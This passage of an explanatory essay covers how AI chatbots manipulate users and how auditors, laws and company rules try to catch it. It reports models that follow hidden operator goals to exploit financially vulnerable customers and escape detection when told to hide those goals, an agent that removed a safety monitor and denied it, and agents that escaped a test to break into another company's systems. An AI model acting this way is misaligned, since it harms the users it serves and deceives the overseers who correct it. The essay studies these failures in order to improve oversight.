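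Only OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did not follow the goal, pushing it in about 2% of replies or fewer. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3% of replies when the instruction was open, but was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than those who weren't. It advised one customer who was short of money not to buy the $120 seat selection it was supposed to sell. Developers can evidently build models that resist such instructions, at least in this test.

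The scenarios were artificial, each with one message, one reply and two options. The operator's goal always conflicted with the model's own advice, whereas a real business may sell something that suits the customer. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether customers would have followed the advice, so their study is strong evidence of what assistants will write for an operator but does not show how many people would lose money.

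### Detecting exploitation from a conversation

An outside auditor can often see what a customer and an assistant wrote but not the system prompt. Jiang and colleagues trained small language models to judge, from the conversation alone, whether a reply that pushed an option was exploitative or ordinary sales talk. These detectors were right 79% of the time when they saw only the reply, and 83% when they also saw the customer's message. Larger general-purpose models without this training were right at most 62% of the time, and random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

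The detectors were least reliable for the vulnerable customers who most needed protection. The better detector missed about 30% of exploitative replies to customers who were short of money, but no more than about 10% of those to customers who weren't. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because a sympathetic assistant also mentions the customer's troubles, so comfort and pressure use many of the same words. The detectors also did worse on a kind of vulnerability missing from their training, so an auditor whose detectors were trained on debt and anxiety might miss an assistant that exploits grief.

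Finding out who is responsible is harder still. The models with freely available weights pushed the same option in 13.9% of replies even without a goal, so a pushy reply doesn't prove that the operator asked for one. A detector could usually tell the difference unless the operator also told the assistant to hide its goal. On those replies it did little better than chance, scoring 61% for the models with freely available weights and 53% for proprietary models it had not seen before, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Two people who tried the task on 50 of these replies were right 56% and 66% of the time.

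Training the detector on several kinds of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the figure from 53% to 84%. But the detector did worse on styles of instruction it had not seen, and businesses can invent new ways to hide a goal. The exploitation itself was still detectable when the goal was hidden, so an auditor could tell an airline that its assistant was exploiting passengers even if the auditor could not prove that the airline had requested it.

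Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms hosting assistants could make operators register their commercial goals. An auditor could then look up the goal instead of guessing it. This would work well for honest businesses, but a lender that tells its assistant to exploit fear is unlikely to register that instruction, so someone would still need the power to read the system prompt.

### Why most flags could be false alarms

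The 79% figure comes from tests in which half the replies were exploitative. The share would probably be much smaller in real use, which changes how far an auditor can trust each flag. Suppose, for example, that 5% of 10,000 replies are exploitative and that the detector is right 79% of the time on both kinds of reply.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative replies | 395 | 105 | 500 |
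| Other replies | 1,995 | 7,505 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,390 | 7,610 | 10,000 |

Only 395 of the 2,390 flags are correct, or about one in six. The detector wrongly flags about a fifth of harmless replies, and there are so many harmless replies that the false flags outnumber the correct ones. If only one reply in 1,000 were exploitative, about one flag in 270 would be correct.

Jiang and colleagues' own test under more realistic conditions gave better results. They ran detectors on a collection in which 9.1% of replies were exploitative, and 53% to 65% of the detectors' flags were correct. This task was easier because many of the harmless replies weren't promoting anything, but the detectors still missed at least a third of the exploitative replies.

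A regulator therefore shouldn't fine a company because of one flag, but it can still use flags to decide where to look. With the figures in the table, the detector would flag 23.9% of the lender's replies, compared with 21% for a business that never exploited anyone. Over 10,000 replies each, that difference is too large to be chance. It might still have an innocent cause, since a lender's customers mention money troubles more often and a sympathetic reply can set off the detector. People would have to read a sample of the flagged replies before accusing anyone.

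An auditor could also avoid the problem of rare cases by posing as a customer. For example, she could send the lender's assistant 500 messages written as if by people who are short of money and 500 otherwise identical messages written as if by people who aren't. She couldn't get Jiang and colleagues' full measure, because that requires removing the hidden instruction, but if the assistant pushed the loan much harder on the first group, she would have good grounds to demand the system prompt. This method suits shops and lenders better than companion chatbots, whose influence may build up over months.

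### Getting real conversations

Real conversations are the best evidence of what users encounter, and companies hold nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues had access to Claude conversations because two of them worked at Anthropic. They used software that summarises patterns across many conversations, so that nobody had to read individual users' chats without permission. They found signs of severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis, in about one conversation in 300. The same method could let an outside auditor study private chats on a company's computers, if the company agreed or the law required it.

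Without that access, researchers depend on users who donate their chats. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI, but only 145 remained after the researchers removed very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. Users chose which chats to share, and the transcripts did not show how the companies or users had configured the chatbots.

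Auditors can also obtain conversations through European privacy law. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people with at least 100 conversations each used their right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to request their data from OpenAI, then gave their conversations to the researchers. Requesting a whole history makes it harder to leave out the embarrassing parts, although people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. A regulator could ask people who complain about a chatbot to do the same.

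Companies have reasonable objections to giving outsiders more access. Conversations contain secrets that users never agreed to share, and access to a model can help a rival copy it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how well auditors could do with less. For estimating whether a simple model treated two groups of people differently, more data and computing power helped more than access to the model's internal workings. But internal access was decisive for detecting whether a company had substituted a different response for the model's real one. It also helped detect lies by language models, though most of the benefit came from seeing just one layer of the model's internal calculations.

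These results suggest that an audit of the lender could begin with test messages and donated chats. If the auditor suspected that the lender had given her a cleaned-up version of the assistant, she would need deeper access. The tests of substituted responses used small models built for the experiment, so they are only a rough guide to how much access she would need to audit a large chatbot.

### What European law lets auditors see

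The EU's Digital Services Act has the strongest access rules. The largest online platforms and search engines must undergo independent audits every year, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) cites reports by accountants who audited Facebook and Instagram. Belli (2026), who worked on the Act's data-access rules in 2024, writes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that the Act also gives researchers a right to public and private data for studying systemic risks.

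The Act can apply to chatbots that belong to a large platform or search engine. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a study of how chatbots handle elections, cites the European Commission's requests to six platforms and two search engines for information about the risks of generative AI. But the lender's app is far too small to count as a very large platform, so these audit duties would not apply to it.

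The general-purpose AI code of practice, which is voluntary and accompanies the EU's AI Act, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code, like the Act's ban on manipulation, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. This makes testing difficult, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to find out whether a model is capable of it. They have to use small stakes, such as a one-dollar bonus, and estimate what would happen if someone's savings were at stake.

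The code is also poorly suited to detecting hidden sales instructions. A developer can test how its model responds to a manipulative system prompt, as Jiang and colleagues did, but the test would not show which businesses use one.

### What American audit laws cover

California has come closest to requiring audits for manipulation, but only for some chatbots. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, was enacted in September 2026 and builds on the state's earlier rules for companion chatbots. From July 2027, companies that let children use these chatbots will have to assess risks before release and undergo independent audits (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The assessments must cover severe psychological harm and financial harm, among others. A company could therefore face problems under the law if its chatbot made a child dependent by pleading with her to stay, provided the dependence were severe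 enough.

The law excludes customer-service chatbots, so neither the airline Jiang and colleagues describe nor the lender would need an audit. Adults would benefit only if a company made the same changes for everyone. The audit reports will be confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). This may make companies more candid with their auditors, but parents won't be able to use the reports to compare chatbots.

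California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, is even less likely to uncover manipulation. Goyal and colleagues explain that companies must report only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. The reporting rules did not cover even a serious security incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

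### Access that companies can withdraw

Belli helped found Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017, when social media companies were beginning to share internal data with outside researchers. No US law required them to continue. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to monitor Facebook and Instagram.

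Belli sees chatbot companies following the same path, since they choose their own tests and ask the public to trust the results. Belli argues that both the AI Act and SB 53 rely mainly on companies to assess themselves. Losing voluntary access would do even more damage with chatbots than it did with social media. Researchers could still look at public posts after Twitter raised its prices, but only the user and the company can see a private chat. If Anthropic stopped allowing studies like Sharma and colleagues', outsiders would have no comparable source.

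As an alternative, Belli points to European food law, under which the law defines what is safe, businesses keep records, and national authorities take samples. Sampling chatbot replies would be easy enough, but setting a limit would be harder because there is no agreed safe level of manipulation, as there is for bacteria. A regulator could start with a measurable rule, such as one that forbids a lender's assistant from recommending a loan more often to people who say they are desperate than to otherwise identical customers who say they aren't. Inspectors could test that with paired messages, without deciding whether every sympathetic sentence was manipulative.

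## Whether AI companies and platforms can police themselves

A developer can test its own model with paired messages without waiting for an inspector or a law. It can also check the results against millions of real conversations and correct the model for everyone at once. When an update made GPT-4o flatter people, OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and users did not have to change a setting.

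Companies can also revise their rules quickly. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, the written rules for its models, in May 2024. It had reached the eighth version by October 2026, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The EU's Digital Fairness Act, if it passes, will apply only a year after it enters into force. Cheong (2024) argues in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* that governments often lack detailed knowledge of how AI systems work and that even the leading companies are still learning, so regulation should make use of what insiders know.

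A developer can also forbid conduct that the law doesn't prohibit. For example, it could bar its model from exploiting borrowers' fears even if each borrower loses only $90, without having to prove significant harm.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The current Model Spec, which OpenAI announced on 29 October in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

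OpenAI's firmest commitments, the "red lines" in its *Model Spec* (2025), include a promise not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found that the red lines had not changed.

OpenAI also has rules about emotional attachment. The 2025 version prohibits the model from forming any relationship with a user that undermines their capacity or desire for human relationships, and businesses cannot override this. In one example of a forbidden reply, the chatbot tells a user who has romantic feelings for it, "you mean the world to me". OpenAI clarified its principles on relationships with teenagers in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The October revision adds that the model should encourage contact with other people where this fits the user's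 goals, and should not become a substitute for it.

An example in the new version shows how OpenAI wants its models to respect a user's choices. A user who once asked for help to stop ordering sweets on impulse now asks for a chocolate lava cake. Placing the order at once would ignore the earlier request, and refusing would take that request too far. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait, which a shop trying to sell as many cakes as possible would not ask.

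Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, so it could tell a smoker that his daughter would miss him. If a person would be upset to learn how Claude was influencing them, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because the conversations are valuable and not because they feel compelled.

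Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character. An auditor can more easily check whether a model broke a specific rule, but a general commitment to treating people honestly may cover a tactic that nobody thought to ban.

### What a business may tell the model to do

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by rules that it sets for particular products or age groups, the operator's instructions, and the user's. (OpenAI calls operators "developers".)

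Suppose a lender uses the system prompt to tell the model to recommend the company's products when they suit the customer. The model approaches questions objectively by default, but operators can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective. No higher rule stops a lender from promoting its own loans, so the model should comply. Anthropic likewise tells Claude to follow instructions that plausibly have a legitimate business purpose. People who open a lender's app would expect it to recommend the lender's loans.

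Now suppose the prompt includes an instruction to remind frightened customers about eviction just before offering the loan. That instruction conflicts with OpenAI's red line on manipulation and its usage policies. Under Anthropic's constitution, operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not use it against them, and the constitution specifically rules out false urgency and exploiting emotions. The model should ignore the instruction and still help the customer work out how to pay for her car repair.

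The model could mention eviction under the first instruction too, because the customer needs to know if the loan repayments would leave her unable to pay next month's rent. Unlike the reminder, which is there to frighten her into taking the loan, this warning helps her judge it.

An instruction to present the loan as the best fit and "keep alternatives brief" is harder to classify. The 2025 Model Spec prohibits steering people by concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively, which seems to describe this instruction exactly. But the rule covers only the model's own agenda, and this agenda is the lender's. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new version's examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. A lender's request to play down cheaper options would have been more useful than most of those examples.

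OpenAI argues that operators should have broad latitude because those who restrict users too much will lose business in an open market. This is reasonable for restrictions that users can see. A customer whose assistant refuses to discuss other lenders can go elsewhere, but one whose assistant describes other lenders in a discouraging tone may not realise she has a reason to leave.

### Secret instructions

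The 2025 Model Spec also tells models to keep operators' instructions private by default. In one of its examples, a shop instructs its assistant to use empathetic language when refusing a refund. If a customer asks, the assistant may say that it isn't authorised to give refunds, but it may not reveal that the shop told it to sound empathetic.

Secrecy does little harm in that example, because the customer still learns what she needs to know about refunds. It could do much more harm in the loan case, where the secret is the reason for the advice. Disclosing a chatbot's goal and instructions was the measure that halved its influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, and OpenAI's default works against such disclosure. The 2025 version forbids models from quietly following instructions in a way that misleads users, except when the operator has marked those instructions as confidential.

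A better rule would let operators keep the wording of their prompts secret but not hide any instruction to favour a product. The lender could still protect its prompt from competitors, and a customer who asked whether the assistant had been told to promote the loan would get an honest answer.

OpenAI promises that people can learn the important rules behind its models' behaviour, but only in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages operators to do the same but does not require it.

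### Whether models follow the rules

When a company publishes a rule for its models, outsiders can see what it has promised and more easily show that a model has broken the rule. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models comply with their developers' specifications, notes that OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update.

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the latest version of its rulebook (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before the release, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but the public depended on the company's willingness to disclose it.

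Compliance with rules on manipulation also varies widely between models. Most of the models Jiang and colleagues tested pushed an operator's hidden goal, but one did not. A customer usually can't tell which model her lender uses, let alone how it performed in a test.

### Persuasion in the companies' risk frameworks

Developers of the most advanced models also publish risk frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks are mainly about catastrophes, and OpenAI and Google have treated persuasion differently.

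OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion in 2024. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle the risk through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The revised framework focuses on severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

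There is a good argument for this change. Any model that explains things well can also persuade, so persuasion is harder for a company to withhold than a recipe for a virus. Rules about how a model behaves may therefore be more useful than a threshold for how persuasive it can be. But a risk framework commits a company to test a model before release and act on the result, and a rule about behaviour doesn't necessarily do either. OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which covers harmful manipulation, so the change did not end its commitments on the subject.

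Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result.

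This gives Google a reason to keep measuring how strongly its models influence people, as Akbulut and colleagues did. But it would not protect the lender's customers, because a model far below the critical level can still sell unsuitable loans. For everyday manipulation, the rules for models and operators matter more than either framework.

### What a company loses by going first

The Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. That goal gives the company a reason to avoid scandals, but a feature that subtly keeps people using a product may never cause one.

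Suppose two companion apps compete for the same users, and both have a chatbot that says "one more thing" whenever someone tries to leave. The table gives invented monthly profits for one company, depending on what its rival does. The companies are alike, so the same figures apply to the rival.

| What the company does | Profit if the rival drops the line | Profit if the rival keeps it |
|---|---|---|
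| Drops the line | $10 million | $6 million |
| Keeps the line, with no rule against it | $13 million | $8 million |
| Keeps the line, with an expected penalty of $4 million | $9 million | $4 million |

With no rule, the company earns more by keeping the line, whatever its rival does. If the rival drops it, the company earns $13 million by keeping it and $10 million by dropping it. If the rival keeps it, the company earns $8 million by keeping it and $6 million by dropping it. Both companies therefore keep the line and earn $8 million each, although each would earn $10 million if both dropped it. When both use the line, neither gains customers from the other, but some people still get annoyed and give up companion apps.

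A penalty that applies to both companies, whether under a ban on the tactic or a duty of care like the one Maloney proposes, can make dropping the line more profitable for each company regardless of what the other does, as in the bottom row. The expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, has to exceed $3 million, the most that a company can gain by keeping the line. If regulators catch one offender in ten, the fine must be more than $30 million.

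The two companies could also agree to drop the line. Each could check on the other by opening its app and saying goodbye, so the agreement might last. It would be much harder to check an agreement about system prompts.

The example assumes that the line mostly takes users from a rival. It may instead take time from users' sleep and friends, so that both companies gain when both use it. Suppose each would then earn $11 million. Neither would want a rule, and a $4 million penalty might not be enough, because if one company kept the line, the other would earn $7 million by keeping it too and $6 million by dropping it. De Freitas and colleagues found that the "one more thing" line prolonged chats without making people more inclined to abandon the app, which makes this a realistic worry.

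Some companies will accept lower profits to avoid manipulating users, and others can sell honesty as a feature. The wellness app Flourish did not use manipulative messages when users said goodbye, but this protects only its own users. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to keep overall risk from rising meaningfully.

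### App stores and hosting platforms

App stores could apply a common rule without a new law, because a companion app that Apple or Google removes loses access to a huge number of phones. Apple already tells developers in its code of conduct that apps should never prey on users, and it prohibits manipulative practices such as tricking users into purchases. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive replies without leaving the app.

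These rules are hard to apply to a conversation. An app store reviews the app a company submits, but the chatbot's replies usually come from the company's own servers and can change without another review. Google's reporting button depends on users recognising a problem, and they are more likely to report an insult than a flattering sales pitch. App stores have also failed at simpler tasks, such as giving Character.AI a suitable age rating.

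App stores have a conflict of interest too, because they generally take a commission on in-app subscriptions and purchases. When an app's clingy reply to a goodbye persuades someone to keep paying, the store may earn more as well. Still, a store could cheaply test the most popular companion apps every month by posing as a user and saying goodbye.

Companies that run models for other businesses are better placed to find hidden instructions than outside auditors, who have to guess at the operator's goal from the conversation. Whenever the lender's assistant answers a customer through a developer's API, the system prompt passes through the developer's servers. The developer could scan prompts for instructions to exploit fear or debt and ask a person to review the suspicious ones.

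Operators would object that their prompts contain business secrets, and a dishonest operator could use vaguer language, such as "stress the importance of secure housing". The developer could test how the model behaves with the prompt. But it would risk losing a paying customer each time it enforced the rule, so it has some reason not to check carefully.

None of this works if the lender downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers. The platform that hosts the download can set licence terms and remove models built for abuse, but it doesn't see the system prompt or the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger one, so a lender could avoid a developer's rules without losing much persuasive power.

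### Review boards inside AI companies

Cheong thinks that eliminating AI manipulation is unrealistic and proposes supervised self-regulation instead. Large AI developers would have to set up AI Subject Review Boards, modelled on the institutional review boards that protect participants in US academic research. A federal agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the guidelines.

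The comparison with research fits because companies routinely experiment on their users. Cheong points out that users, like research participants, may agree to something without understanding the risks. The boards would assess risks to people's psychological wellbeing and their ability to think for themselves. They would also require measures to reduce harm, monitor systems after release, and check that companies explain how AI may influence users.

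For example, a product manager who wanted to test the "one more thing" line on a million people would first have to take the plan to the board. The board could ask the company to measure how many users tried and failed to cut down, as well as how many stayed. It could also exclude teenagers and set a level of harm at which the test would stop. These changes are easy to make, but a manager with a retention target has little reason to suggest them.

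The proposal covers large AI developers, so it would miss a lender that wrote a manipulative prompt for someone else's model. Cheong defines manipulation as influence that users are not fully aware of, so a board that adopted this definition might approve a chatbot that openly begs people to stay.

The board's independence is the greatest difficulty, because the company would presumably appoint and pay its members. Cheong hopes that federal standards and a professional code of ethics for AI engineers would counter the pressure to make money. The code would build on a proposal by the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma, which includes licences for engineers and penalties for ethical breaches. An engineer who could lose her licence would have a stronger reason to refuse to build a manipulative feature, and could more easily justify her refusal to her manager.

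The board would also need the power to stop a release. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite some of its own testers' doubts, and it might also have overruled a board that could only advise.
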